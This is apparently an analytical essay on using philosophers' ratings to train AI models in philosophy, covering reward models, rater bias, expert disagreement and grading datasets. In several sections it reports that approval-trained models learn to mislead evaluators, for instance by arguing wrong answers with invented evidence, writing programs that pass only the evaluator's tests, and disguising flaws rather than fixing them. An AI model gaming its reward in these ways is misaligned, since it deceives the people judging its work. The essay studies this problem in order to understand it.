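In 2009, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein published a joint paper on when to trust experts' intuitions. Kahneman had spent decades documenting errors in intuitive judgment, while Klein had studied people such as firefighters, whose quick decisions are often good. They agreed that the situation must contain regular patterns that a person could learn to recognize, and that the person must have practised for a long time with prompt, accurate feedback. Chess meets both conditions, since similar positions call for similar moves and a good opponent soon punishes a mistake. Picking individual stocks does not, because prices are too hard to predict.

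Kahneman and Klein also retell a story about misleading feedback. An early twentieth-century doctor believed he could sense which patients were about to develop typhoid. He felt their tongues without washing his hands between patients, so he spread the disease and his predictions kept coming true.

Weinberg and colleagues used psychological research on expertise to question philosophers' intuitions. They found no good reason to believe that better-organized concepts, mastery of established theories, or practical skill in thinking about hypothetical cases would protect philosophers from the errors that laypeople make.

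In ethics, a teacher's feedback can also mislead. If most philosophers are mistaken about Push, a student who gives a different verdict will learn the same mistake from her teacher. She could instead apply a theory she has mastered, but then she couldn't use her verdict as evidence for that theory.

*Why the Empirical Study of Non-Philosophical Expertise Does Not Undermine the Status of Philosophical Expertise* argues that research on other kinds of expert does not justify this scepticism. The argument has some force, because psychologists mostly study skills they can score, and people can usually get feedback on those skills. Psychologists would therefore rarely have found expertise without feedback even if it were common. But this only leaves the question open, and the experiments on order and wording give separate reasons to doubt philosophers' verdicts.

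Buckwalter, in *Intuition Fail*, suggests that philosophers' failures may be like the known limitations of genuine experts in other fields, whose skill can be very narrow. Kilov, in *The brittleness of expertise and why it matters*, stresses that experts often cannot transfer their skill even to tasks that seem similar. Chess masters remember positions from real games far better than beginners do, but lose most of this advantage when the pieces are arranged at random. A philosopher who is good at assessing journal articles might likewise be worse at assessing essays by a language model. Kuhn's philosophers did reason well about crime and unemployment without special knowledge of either, but a sample of five is too small to show how well such skill transfers.

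### Expertise in using intuitions

Egler and Ross agree that philosophers' intuitions are unlikely to be much less biased than other people's. They think philosophers' expertise lies in what they do with intuitions, such as assessing them and fitting them together. They also think some philosophers have particular skills that protect them from particular mistakes, and they reject the idea of a single philosophical skill that either prevents bias or doesn't.

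People may say that a woman knows where her car is, then take it back when someone mentions that a thief could have moved it. The philosopher Jennifer Nagel attributes such reversals to a bias, the tendency to imagine that other people share our information. On her account, we are now thinking about thieves, so we fault the woman for ignoring a possibility that never occurred to her. A philosopher who knows about this bias may still feel that the woman doesn't know, but has a reason to give that feeling less weight.

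Kahneman and Klein observed that professionals can be skilled at some parts of their job and not at others. Philosophers get much better feedback on arguments than on verdicts. Logic exercises have right answers. If a student fails to notice that "free" means one thing in a premise and another in the conclusion, her teacher can point this out, and she will usually see the mistake. The same is true if she objects to something her opponent never said. So it is reasonable to expect philosophers to be good at finding such flaws, and the LSAT results fit this expectation.

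Philosophers get much poorer feedback when they disagree about whether a premise is plausible. They also learn from one another's reactions, and seminars and journals reward ingenious arguments as well as sound ones. Years of this practice could make someone better at recognizing what impresses philosophers.

### How disagreement limits accuracy

Philosophers disagree so much that we can work out a limit on how often they are right, even without an answer key. David Bourget and David Chalmers surveyed philosophers in 2009 and again in 2020, when about 1,800 took part. The table gives the share who accepted or leaned towards each answer. The first three rows are from 2020, and the last is from 2009, as Byrd reports it.

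| Question | Answers | Highest possible average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Should one divert the trolley, as in Switch? | Yes 63%, no 13% | 63% |
| Should one push someone into its path, as in Push? | No 56%, yes 22% | 56% |
| Do we have free will? | Yes, even if earlier causes determine our actions 59%; yes, but only because they don't 19%; no 11% | 59% |
| Which type of ethical theory is right? | Deontology 26%, consequentialism 24%, virtue ethics 18% | 26% |

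The remaining participants gave other answers, such as "undecided". Consequentialism is the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. Deontologists judge acts by duties or rules, and virtue ethicists start from what makes a person good.

The limit in the last column follows from arithmetic. If exactly one of several answers is right, the raters' average accuracy is the share who chose that answer. Whichever answer is right, that share cannot be larger than the share who chose the most popular answer.

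If exactly one of the three types of ethical theory is right, at most 26% of the philosophers in the 2009 survey chose correctly. If virtue ethics is right, only 18% did. Average accuracy across the four questions is at most 51%, the mean of the last column, and it is that high only if the most popular answer to every question is right.

The limit does not apply if more than one answer is acceptable. If diverting the trolley is permissible but not required, for instance, neither "yes" nor "no" is quite right. The limit also does not restrict how accurate a panel's majority verdict can be. If the most popular answer to each question is right, a panel that adopts it will always be right, even though many of its members are wrong.

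A developer could raise the limit by hiring only people who agree with one another, but this would not necessarily make the panel more accurate. A panel of only consequentialists would have a limit of 100% on the question about ethical theories, but its actual accuracy on that question would be zero if consequentialism is false.

### Why the limit does not carry over to the steps of an argument

The bystander objection to utilitarianism has two premises and a conclusion:

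1. Utilitarianism implies that one should kill an innocent bystander whenever this saves several other people.
2. It is sometimes wrong to do so.
3. So utilitarianism is false.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and a utilitarian can see this as well as anyone else. Raters can also check the first premise without choosing a theory. Utilitarians who judge general rules by their consequences, rather than each act, can deny that their version has this implication. An essay that ignores them has a gap that a deontologist should notice too.

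We therefore can't infer from the 26% figure how accurately philosophers judge these steps. They could be split evenly between three ethical theories and still all judge correctly whether the conclusion follows. The same arithmetic applies to any yes-or-no question about a step, but we have to use the raters' answers to that question. If 80% say the conclusion follows and 20% say it doesn't, their average accuracy is at most 80%. To calculate the limit for grading, we need to know how much experts agree about the arguments themselves.

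The second premise is a moral verdict much like the one on Push. So if the grade depends on whether that premise is true, philosophers' disagreement about such cases again limits their accuracy. A rater can partly avoid this by giving separate scores for how plausible the premises are and how well they support the conclusion.

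## How a rater's errors enter a trained model

A philosopher's mistakes carry over into a trained model only if they are consistent. Random mistakes mostly average out when a developer collects many ratings, and shuffling the answers cancels out a preference for whichever comes second. Neither precaution works against errors caused by wording, because the model being trained produces the wording.

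### What a reward model learns from comparisons

Raters often say which of two answers is better instead of scoring each one. To turn these choices into rewards, developers usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians, Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, published in 1952. It gives each answer a reward, *r*, and assumes that a rater's choice between answers A and B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

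P(A preferred to B) = σ(*r*(A) − *r*(B)), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*x*))

The logistic function, σ, turns any number into a probability. If the rewards are equal, each answer has a 50% chance of winning. If A's reward is higher by 1, A wins 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 2, A wins 88% of the time. The formula can also be used to calculate the difference in reward from how often an answer wins. If 73% of philosophers prefer the infinity objection to utilitarianism over the bystander objection, the infinity essay's reward must be higher by the log odds of 73%, which is about 1.

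During training, the reward model assigns a reward to each of the two answers. The developers adjust the model so that it gives the raters' choices the highest possible probability. Only the differences between rewards matter, because adding 10 to every reward would leave the predictions unchanged.

The formula has no term for truth. If most philosophers prefer an essay with a false premise, the rewards that best fit their choices rank that essay highest, and a reward model that ranked it lower would count as less accurate.

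Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish between an answer's correctness, the approval it would get from a person with limited time, and the reward used in training, which only imitates that approval. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the technical name for approval-based training. Sometimes a model earns a high reward through a quirk of the reward model, for example by producing barely readable text that scores well. Developers can catch this by reading a few answers. They have a much harder time catching a model that exploits a weakness the reward model learned from people, because they probably have the same weakness themselves.

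### Random errors and order errors

Suppose the infinity essay deserves 6 points and the bystander essay 5, and each philosopher's score misses the right one by a random amount, typically 2 points. (These numbers are invented, as are those in all the examples before the experiments below.) If one philosopher scores each essay, the worse essay gets the higher score about 36% of the time. With 100 scores for each essay, the typical error in the average falls to 2/√100, or 0.2 points, and the worse essay gets the higher average about once in 5,000 times.

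Few developers will buy 100 ratings of a single essay. They don't need to, because they fit the reward model to all their ratings together, and random mistakes about individual essays don't form a pattern it could learn. In comparisons, random error pulls the percentages towards 50%, so the reward model learns smaller differences between essays, but the same essay stays ahead.

Using more raters reduces error only if their mistakes are independent. If philosophers have all learned from the same textbooks to overlook a certain gap in an argument, asking a hundred of them won't reveal it.

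Now suppose a rater adds a point to whichever essay she reads second. If the infinity essay comes first, both essays get 6, and more ratings in the same order would only make the false tie look more certain. If the infinity essay comes second, it gets 7 and the bystander essay gets 5. When half of the raters read each order, the averages are 6.5 and 5.5, which restores the one-point gap.

When raters choose between essays instead of scoring them, the order error cancels less exactly. Say the infinity essay's reward should be higher by 0.5, so that 62% of raters would choose it if order had no effect, and that coming second adds 1 to an essay's reward. Then 82% choose the infinity essay when it comes second and 38% when it comes first. The average is 60%, which corresponds to a difference in reward of 0.4, so the better essay still gets the higher reward, but by slightly less than it should.

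Order effects between answers are a minor problem if the developer randomizes the order, but the developer can't shuffle the cases inside an essay. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiments, people were more likely to give pushing the hiker (Push) and diverting the boxcar (Switch) the same score if they read Push first. An essay arguing that the two are equally bad would presumably convince more readers if it described Push first. If raters reward essays that do so, the reward model can learn to favour that arrangement, just as it can learn to favour a particular wording, and the trained model will use it with everyone.

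### Errors that a model can exploit

Imagine a rater whose scores follow a simple rule:

score = quality + ½ × persuasive style

"Persuasive style" here means whatever makes an essay more convincing without making it better, such as a confident tone or a moving example that distracts from a weak premise. Clear writing counts as quality. The infinity essay has a quality of 6 and a style of 2, so it scores 7. The bystander essay, with a quality of 5 and a style of 6, scores 8.

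The rater therefore prefers the worse essay. If her colleagues follow the same rule, averaging a thousand scores still gives 8 for the worse essay and 7 for the better one, whichever essay they read first. If we treat the scores as rewards in the Bradley–Terry formula, the worse essay wins 73% of comparisons.

The experiments on wording randomly assigned philosophers to read that people would be "saved" or would "die". Approval-based training instead makes whichever wording scores better more common in the model's answers. The two wordings strongly affected philosophers' choices in the disease problem, so a model that earned approval by defending the gamble would probably learn to describe the outcomes in terms of deaths.

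Reading also gives a philosopher less control over words than writing does. *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (Daily Nous, 2026) contrasts a colleague who draws on intuitive expertise to try to find the right words with one who gives "passive after-the-fact assent" to words from a language model. The post is about whose writing to take seriously, but a rater is much like the second colleague. She can mark an essay down for a phrase that strikes her as wrong, but if a phrase is slightly misleading and reads well, she may never think of a more accurate one.

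The damage depends on how easily the model can improve each part of its score. Suppose each point of quality adds one point to the score and takes four units of training effort, while each point of style adds half a point and takes one unit. With 12 units, the model could raise its score by 3 points by improving only quality, or by 6 points by improving only style. A developer who looked only at the scores would think the second improvement was twice as large, although the essays in the second case would be no better than before.

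More generally, improving style raises the rating more per unit of effort than improving quality does when the rater's weight on style, multiplied by the effort quality takes relative to style, is greater than 1. The table keeps the effort for each the same and changes only the rater.

| Rater's weight on style | Score per unit of effort on quality | Score per unit of effort on style | What training mainly improves |
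|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | Style |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | Either |
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.1 | Quality |

A rater can therefore be useful without being immune to style. Someone with a weight of 0.1 still makes mistakes, but training on her scores would mostly produce better essays.

Quality and style both get harder to improve as a model gets better, so training would probably raise both. But it could also lower quality. For example, the bystander objection looks stronger if the essay never mentions utilitarians who judge general rules instead of individual acts. If leaving them out lowers quality by 1 point and raises style by 4, the score goes up by 1.

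### Convincing philosophers and being right

Michael Dickens, who writes the newsletter Philosophical Multicore, raises this problem in *Can AI make advancements in moral philosophy by writing proofs?*, a post from April 2026. He worries that training AI to be better at philosophy would make it better at persuading people of incorrect philosophical positions, because it is so hard to tell whether a position is correct. The argument behind this worry goes roughly as follows:

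1. There is no clean way to check whether a philosophical argument is correct, especially in ethics.
2. So a developer who wants a model to improve at philosophy will naturally ask professional philosophers to judge its arguments.
3. Training on their judgments rewards whatever makes philosophers approve of an argument.
4. Philosophers sometimes approve of arguments for reasons other than their being correct.
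5. So the training teaches the model to convince philosophers, which is different from being correct.

Dickens makes an exception for formal proofs, such as a proof that several attractive principles about the value of populations contradict one another. People can check such a proof, though it doesn't show which principle to give up.

The argument is convincing, and the experiments on order and wording support its fourth premise, at least for verdicts on cases. But it shows only that philosophers' approval of an answer doesn't guarantee that the answer is correct. The conclusion would still hold if a model nearly always convinced philosophers with sound arguments. To show that training would make philosophical advice worse, or leave it no better, one must also argue that other ways of convincing philosophers are easier for a model to learn than giving sound arguments. *The Epistemic Costs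 of Super-Persuasive AI* makes a related claim about AI in general, that technical problems in training make it plausible that extremely persuasive systems will not be reliably truthful.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI and philosophical reasoning, thinks that even without rhetorical tricks, people who start out philosophically confused can come to find any of several incompatible philosophies highly plausible, depending on the path they take. His examples are analytic philosophy, continental philosophy and the non-Western traditions. He sees little assurance that an AI trained directly to give plausible answers will lead anyone to the truth. He would rather train it in a different way that gives independent reason to expect competence, and use plausibility only to check for errors.

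On this view, a philosopher could read an essay slowly, ignore its style and still reward a mistake, because her sense of what is plausible comes from a tradition that went wrong. In terms of the invented rule, the error would be in what she counts as quality, so hiring more careful philosophers from the same tradition wouldn't help.

One reply to Dai is that everyone relies on plausibility in the end, since even a philosopher who works alone keeps the ideas that seem good to her and drops the rest. This is true, but she is no cleverer when she produces her arguments than when she checks them. When she rates essays by a model, the model may be able to produce thousands of arguments and may have learned which ones she likes.

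### How far approval and correctness overlap

A more optimistic reply is that experts catch many bad arguments. In Cooper and colleagues' dataset, for example, the critique that misread the premise about Aunt Dahlia's beliefs got almost no credit. A model has to stop making such mistakes to score better, so its essays improve.

In *Language models are persuasive*, Stafford considers a similar possibility for persuasion in general, that language models may persuade best with facts and evidence. If so, a more persuasive model might also be more informative. He also describes the pessimistic view that people who can't find suitable facts will make them up.

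Pessimists can accept that approval and correctness overlap. Their concern is what happens after a model has removed the flaws that philosophers notice. Suppose each of its essays starts with ten flaws, and philosophers notice eight. Fixing those eight raises both the score and the quality. Fixing the other two would improve the essays without raising the score, so training doesn't reward it. Once those eight are fixed, only changes in style raise the score. With a sharper philosopher who notices nine flaws, the model reaches this point later, but it still reaches it. It may reach it sooner if hiding a flaw from philosophers is easier than fixing it.

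The dispute therefore depends on how many flaws philosophers miss in a model's essays, and on whether it is easier for the model to fix a flaw or to disguise it. Both could change as models improve. Any philosopher can see a weak model's mistakes, so training on approval may look safest with weak models, even though that is where it is least needed.

It also matters whether a model can learn to reason well from something other than philosophers' ratings. Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?* proposes comparing AI methods on questions with verifiable answers, then using the best one on philosophical questions. Good reasoning habits learned this way would not depend on philosophers' approval. But some misleading kinds of argument may be peculiar to philosophy, and success on verifiable questions would not show that a method avoids them.

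### Training on approval with a hidden answer key

Wen and colleagues tested approval-based training on questions that had right answers, so they could measure approval and correctness separately. In the reading task, a model was given a long passage and a question, chose between two possible answers, and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a program to solve a given problem.

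The researchers trained small language models, with about 7 billion parameters, on rewards meant to imitate human approval. They tried two reward models for the reading task. One imitated people who had judged arguments of this kind without a time limit. The other learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where users ask questions and compare two models' answers. The programming task had too few human ratings to train a reward model, so a program earned the reward if it passed the two simplest tests. Human evaluators similarly wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

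They then asked people to judge answers from before and after this training, without saying which were which. For the reading task, they hired 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. For programming, they hired 10 students who knew the programming language well and had ten minutes per program. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

Approval rose in every case, but correctness barely improved. The false positive rate in the table is the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted as correct, counting only questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

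| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | False positive rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

In the first row, the evaluators ended up doing worse than chance, even though they kept trying. They used the full three minutes on the reading questions both before and after training, and they spent slightly longer on the programs from the trained model.

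The model's arguments changed in ways that resemble the disguised flaws pessimists expect. Before training, the model sometimes began by defending one answer and finished by defending the other, which made its mistakes easy to spot. After training, it argued more consistently for the wrong answer, with more convincing invented evidence and subtler errors in causal reasoning. In one programming example, the trained model's program passed all the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full set, compared with 58.3% for the program it wrote before training.

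When the researchers rewarded correctness instead of approval, the model became more accurate, and its remaining mistakes misled people far less often. This suggests that the problem came from the gap between approval and correctness, not from this kind of training itself.

The experiment is from 2024 and used models that were small even then. Wen and colleagues did not compare more and less capable evaluators, and a philosopher might take an hour over an essay instead of three minutes. However, their first reward model learned from people who had unlimited time, and training with it still produced more convincing wrong answers. The evaluators could also look for the answer in the passage, whereas philosophers have no document that settles whether it is wrong to kill the bystander.

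### Persuasive models and expert persuaders

Later experiments have tested much stronger models. The two described here did not vary the training, so they cannot show whether approval-based training made the models persuasive. *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* (2025), by Adrian de Wynter and Tangming Yuan, reports on informal debates between people and language models. The models often changed the views of participants and audiences. But when the researchers asked models to evaluate the debates, the models' judgments agreed with people's about as often as they would by chance. This is some evidence that a model can argue persuasively without being able to tell which arguments are good, at least by human standards.

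de Wynter and Yuan also found that people were more critical of arguments when they knew or suspected that an AI was involved. Expert raters always know this, which may protect them somewhat. But a rater who compares two AI answers has the same reason to distrust both, so her suspicion will not tell her which one is misleading.

The largest test compared models with professional and competitive persuaders. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. A comparison group discussed a non-political topic with an AI.

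The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation. They shifted opinion by 8.3 points more than the non-political chat did, and the AI models beat them by 4.6 points. The models also beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the non-political chat, canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

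The models' advantage seems to have come from quantity. Elite debaters wrote 54 words per message and took about a minute and a half, while the models wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the models to human length and speed, the models did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Across 13 groups of persuaders, the average number of checkable factual claims per conversation accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. This is a correlation across few groups, and the limits on length and speed changed more than the number of claims, but the researchers found the same link among individual human persuaders.

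The number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than the total number of claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether participants felt that their partner had lied or made things up. Stafford's optimistic possibility therefore needs a qualification, because although information did persuade people, false information persuaded them about as well as true information.

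If philosophers responded in the same way, adding claims would be the kind of easy stylistic change that the invented rater rewards. A model can add a dozen claims to an essay much more easily than it can repair a weak premise.

Hackenburg and colleagues do not show that philosophers respond in this way. The experts in their experiments tried to persuade ordinary participants in online studies. These participants reported how far they agreed with a policy but did not grade the arguments for it. A person can change her mind about a policy while thinking that some of the arguments she heard were poor. She may also change it for good reasons, so a shift in opinion is not necessarily a mistake.

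The researchers had also told the models to persuade, whereas a developer who hires philosophers would normally ask the model for its best answer. And an essay on utilitarianism contains few factual claims to check. If it misleads a philosopher, the cause is more likely to be a loaded example or a premise that sounds more obvious than it is, and these experiments did not measure how effectively those mislead readers.

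Knowing more about the issue protected participants only slightly. The models' advantage over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew less and 5.4 among those who knew more. But even the better-informed participants were not specialists, and knowing about a policy is different from being trained to analyze arguments.

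## How well experts agree when they grade arguments

Few researchers have measured how much experts agree when they grade philosophical arguments, and the results differ widely. In the largest dataset, raters who shared a detailed scoring guide agreed closely. In another study, five people who judged counterexamples to definitions agreed only a little more often than they would by chance.

### The LMCA dataset

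The critiques of the argument about Aunt Dahlia's beliefs come from LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), which is maintained by a team at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. Cooper and colleagues took most of the positions from books, magazines, blogs, forums and students' coursework. The topics include ethics, philosophy of mind, decision theory, politics and AI safety. About half of the critiques the paper covers were written by language models.

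Raters give each critique seven scores between 0 and 1:

| Score | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Centrality | How much it would damage the position if the claims under attack were false |
| Strength | How far the critique refutes those claims |
| Correctness | How much of what the critique claims is true |
| Clarity | How precisely a careful reader can work out what the critique means |
| Dead weight | How much of the critique adds nothing to its case |
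| Single issue | Whether the critique keeps to one point |
| Overall | How good the critique is, all things considered |

Centrality and strength can be roughly understood in terms of probability. Suppose a position holds that X and Y are independent and each 50% likely, and that Z is true if either of them is. The chance of Z is then 1 − 0.5 × 0.5, or 75%. If X were false, the chance of Z would fall by a third, to 50%, so a critique that attacks only X has a centrality of 1/3. If the critique halves the probability of X, its strength is 1/2. Multiplying the two gives 1/6, the share of the position that the critique refutes. The chance of Z falls by the same share, from 75% to 62.5%. To get the overall score, raters start from this product and adjust it for insight, clarity, errors and padding.

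One of the published examples is a short argument for approval voting, in which people may vote for as many candidates as they like. The argument is that this system is simple, stops similar candidates from splitting the vote, and lets people vote honestly without thinking about strategy. The critique is a counterexample to the last claim. Alice likes A slightly more than B and hates C, so her most natural vote is for both A and B. But if she is sure that C will lose and fears that B will beat A, she does better to vote only for A, so she has to think about strategy.

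Four people rated this critique. All of them gave it full or nearly full marks for correctness and clarity.

| Rater | Centrality | Strength | Centrality × strength | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emery Cooper | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| Lukas Finnveden | 0.34 | 0.94 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Chi Nguyen | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Caspar Oesterheld | 0.33 | 0.63 | 0.21 | 0.29 |

The overall scores are close together because everyone thought Alice's case was a good point against one part of the position. The strength scores differ much more, from 0.55 to 0.94. A rater who takes the target to be the narrow claim about strategy will probably find the refutation nearly complete but the claim less important. A rater who takes the target to be the system's expressiveness in general will find the target more important but only partly refuted. Cooper and colleagues found this ambiguity so common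 that they compare raters only on the product of the separate scores.

### Grading arguments instead of conclusions

The four raters did not have to decide whether approval voting is the best system, and avoiding such decisions is the main attraction of grading arguments. Cooper and colleagues also report a case that supports their view that people disagree less about arguments than about conclusions. The raters held opposite views on whether a critique's conclusion was correct, but after discussion they largely agreed on how strong the critique was. This is only one case, but it is the right kind of evidence because the raters disagreed about the conclusion.

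Another item shows why it helps raters to see the surrounding debate. In it, the position is that selecting a deaf child during IVF is morally similar to deafening a newborn baby. The critique appeals to person-affecting views, according to which, roughly, an act is wrong only if it makes things worse for somebody. The newborn could have grown up hearing, but the child selected during IVF would otherwise not have existed. Many people find this persuasive at first, but philosophers have raised well-known objections to person-affecting views. The raters sometimes disagreed about how much those objections should lower the critique's score. They would have had less to disagree about if the position had discussed the objections.

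A rater has to take a view on the conclusion if, for example, a position depends entirely on the existence of God and the critique simply denies that God exists.

### Agreement before and after discussion

To measure agreement, six people rated critiques from the same set of 52, which addressed 19 positions. Four rated the whole set, a fifth rated 43 critiques and a sixth rated 23. They first worked without seeing one another's scores. They then spent seven to eight hours discussing their disagreements in meetings, and more time discussing them in writing. They were supposed to change a score only because of a point about the argument, not just because the others disagreed.

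Cooper and colleagues measure the distance between two sets of ratings as a weighted average of the differences in the scores, with half the weight on the overall score. A distance of 0 means the ratings are identical. The raters' average distances from the group's final average ranged from 0.08 to 0.13 before discussion and from 0.06 to 0.07 afterwards. GPT-5, the best model in the paper, was 0.17 away.

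The final figures slightly overstate how closely the raters agree, because each rater's own scores are part of the average. With four raters, a person's distance from the average of all four is three-quarters of their distance from the average of the other three. Correcting for this raises the distance from 0.07 to about 0.09, which is still much smaller than GPT-5's.

Some of the early disagreement came from slips. Emery Cooper's first ratings were 0.12 from the final average. She then double-checked most of them before seeing anyone else's, and the distance fell to 0.08. (She could consult scores from language models while doing this, but felt that they helped little compared with checking again.)

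Large disagreements arose most often because raters read a text differently or had different views about how much detail a refutation needs. Discussion reduced nearly all of these disagreements to a gap of at most 0.3 between any two raters, but three remained large.

One of the three was about an intuition. The position is that poverty does not make people less free, because only active interference by others can do that. The critique is that it seems odd to call someone unfree to walk around if their government removed their legs at birth, but not if they were born without legs. Three raters gave the critique overall scores between 0.70 and 0.78, while Emery Cooper gave it 0.35. For correctness, the three raters gave it at least 0.90 and Cooper gave it 0.34. Like the bystander objection to utilitarianism, the critique is convincing only to a rater who shares the intuition.

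Another critique concerned a proposal to make every residential district match the country's ethnic proportions, by relocating households if necessary. The objection was that people have a right to choose where they live. Overall scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.70, depending partly on whether the rater thought anyone making the proposal would already have considered and rejected this objection.

Cooper and colleagues found that conflicting intuitions caused far less disagreement than conflicting interpretations. They accept that other raters might have produced a different result.

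### What agreement in a small group can show

The dataset described in the paper contains 442 positions, 951 critiques and 1,458 ratings. By August 2026, it had grown to 560 positions, 1,461 critiques and 2,140 ratings, according to *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026).

Emery Cooper rated all but 16 of these critiques. There are 2,140 ratings for 1,461 critiques, and every critique has at least one, so at most 679 critiques have more than one rating. For at least 782 critiques, more than half of the dataset, the expert score is therefore one researcher's judgment.

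She also rechecked her biggest disagreements with the best language models. This is a sensible way to find slips, but it can only catch mistakes the models didn't share. It would also tend to move her scores towards theirs, making the models look slightly better.

A model's score on LMCA is the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average overall ratings, multiplied by 100, according to Epoch AI. Cooper and colleagues estimate that even the best possible grader would score only about 85, because the experts' ratings contain random error.

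A simple model shows what 85 implies. Suppose each expert score is the score the group would eventually settle on plus a random error. A grader who always gave the settled score would correlate with the experts' scores at

√(variance of settled scores / variance of experts' scores)

Setting this equal to 0.85 and squaring both sides gives 0.72, so about 72% of the variation in the experts' scores reflects differences between critiques, and the other 28% is error. On the same assumptions, two experts' independent scores would correlate at about 0.72.

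The "best possible grader" in this calculation is someone who perfectly predicts what the group would settle on. If every rater scored critiques about infinite quantities 0.2 too high, their agreement would be unaffected and the estimated ceiling would stay at 85. A model that scored these critiques correctly would then lose marks. High agreement therefore rules out large random errors, but not errors that the raters share.

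The raters could easily have made the same errors, because four of the six belong to the same team and they discussed their disagreements at length. We can't tell from their scores whether Kantians, Thomists or continental philosophers would grade the same critiques similarly.

The correlation between raters also depends on the mix of critiques. Suppose half are so bad that everyone gives them 0, while the rest are good and each rater scores them at random between 0.5 and 1. Two raters would agree only by chance about which good critiques were better, but their scores would still correlate at 0.93 because they agree about the bad ones. LMCA is not that extreme, but Cooper and colleagues say that its model-written critiques are disproportionately weak and that scores between about 0.2 and 0.8 are the hardest to determine precisely. A developer training a good model needs raters who can rank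 decent arguments, which is harder than identifying very bad ones.

### How closely models match the experts

In the LMCA paper, GPT-5 was also the best model at ranking critiques of the same position. Its error was 0.080, compared with 0.173 for random guessing. Random guessing gets half of the comparisons wrong, so GPT-5 got roughly 23% wrong, counting mistakes for more when the expert saw a larger difference. Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model, gave an overall score of 0.9 to the critique that misread the premise about Aunt Dahlia's beliefs. No expert gave that critique more than 0.05.

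Newer models do better. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, which is mainly about a model fine-tuned on these ratings, reports an error of 0.050 for Claude Opus 4.8, but the sample was small and may have been easier or harder.

The Conceptual Reasoning Index combines three tests: LMCA (60%), a test of whether a model's answers are consistent (20%), and a test of decision theory (20%). On August 10, 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest index score, 73.6, against an estimated ceiling of about 91. The other two tests can contribute at most 40 points, so Opus 5 must have scored at least 56 on LMCA ((73.6 − 40) / 0.6). Cooper and colleagues describe the best LMCA scores as still well below 85 and loosely estimate that models will start to approach the ceiling around August 2027.

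### The Counterexample Game

Philosophers have tested definitions against counterexamples since Plato. One person proposes a definition, another looks for a case it gets wrong, and the first repairs it. In *The Counterexample Game*, Drucker and Mahowald (2026) had language models do this for 20 concepts, including friend, game and lying. Drucker (a philosopher), Mahowald (a linguist) and three philosophy graduate students then judged 60 counterexamples produced by Claude Opus 4.5.

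Some counterexamples were easy to judge. The model challenged the definition of a game as an activity done for fun by describing a stressed professional poker player who isn't enjoying himself. All five raters accepted this counterexample, because poker is still a game. They all rejected a rural family whose nearest neighbour is two miles away as a counterexample to the idea that neighbours live close together, since two miles can count as close in the countryside.

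Other counterexamples divided the five raters. One was to the definition of accusing as saying that someone did something wrong. In it, a mother tells her child, "You left the milk out again." Three raters accepted the counterexample. A fourth thought that the mother was making an accusation and that the definition covered it. The fifth found the definition ambiguous, because the mother mentions something wrong without saying that it is wrong.

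On average, the raters accepted 32% of the counterexamples. Any two of them gave the same verdict between 57% and 78% of the time, with an average of about 68%. This sounds fairly high, but two people who each accepted 32% at random would agree on 0.32² + 0.68², or about 56%. Cohen's kappa measures how far agreement exceeds this level, so that 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement:

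κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here it is (0.68 − 0.56) / (1 − 0.56), or about 0.27. The values for individual pairs ranged from 0.10 to 0.38.

Opus 4.5 also judged the counterexamples and accepted 60% of them, nearly twice as many as the average person. Of the 300 human judgments, 108 differed from the model's, and in 96 of these the person rejected a counterexample that the model accepted. Yet the average kappa between Opus and one person was 0.33, slightly higher than the average between two people.

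Opus 4.5's higher kappa doesn't show that it judged as well as a person. It matched individual raters 64% of the time, less often than they matched one another. Its kappa is higher only because it accepted so many counterexamples that it would agree with people less often by chance (about 46% of the time). If a developer used it as a reward model for this task, it would therefore reward many counterexamples that philosophers think fail.

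The five raters also scored each counterexample's importance from 1 to 5. The correlation between two raters' scores averaged 0.42, well below the 0.72 that the LMCA ceiling implies. The LMCA raters had a much more detailed scoring guide and many obviously weak critiques to score, both of which would raise agreement.

The tasks also differ in how much they depend on verdicts about particular cases. To judge a counterexample, a rater has to decide whether the case falls under the concept and whether the definition implies otherwise. One counterexample described children playing make-believe without fixed rules. Four of the five people rejected it because they didn't think this was a game, while Opus accepted it and cited developmental psychologists. Everyone could see what the definition implied, so they disagreed only about whether the children were playing a game. Most critiques in LMCA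 probably depend less on a single verdict, which would help explain why experts agree more about them.

### Scoring logic and rhetoric separately

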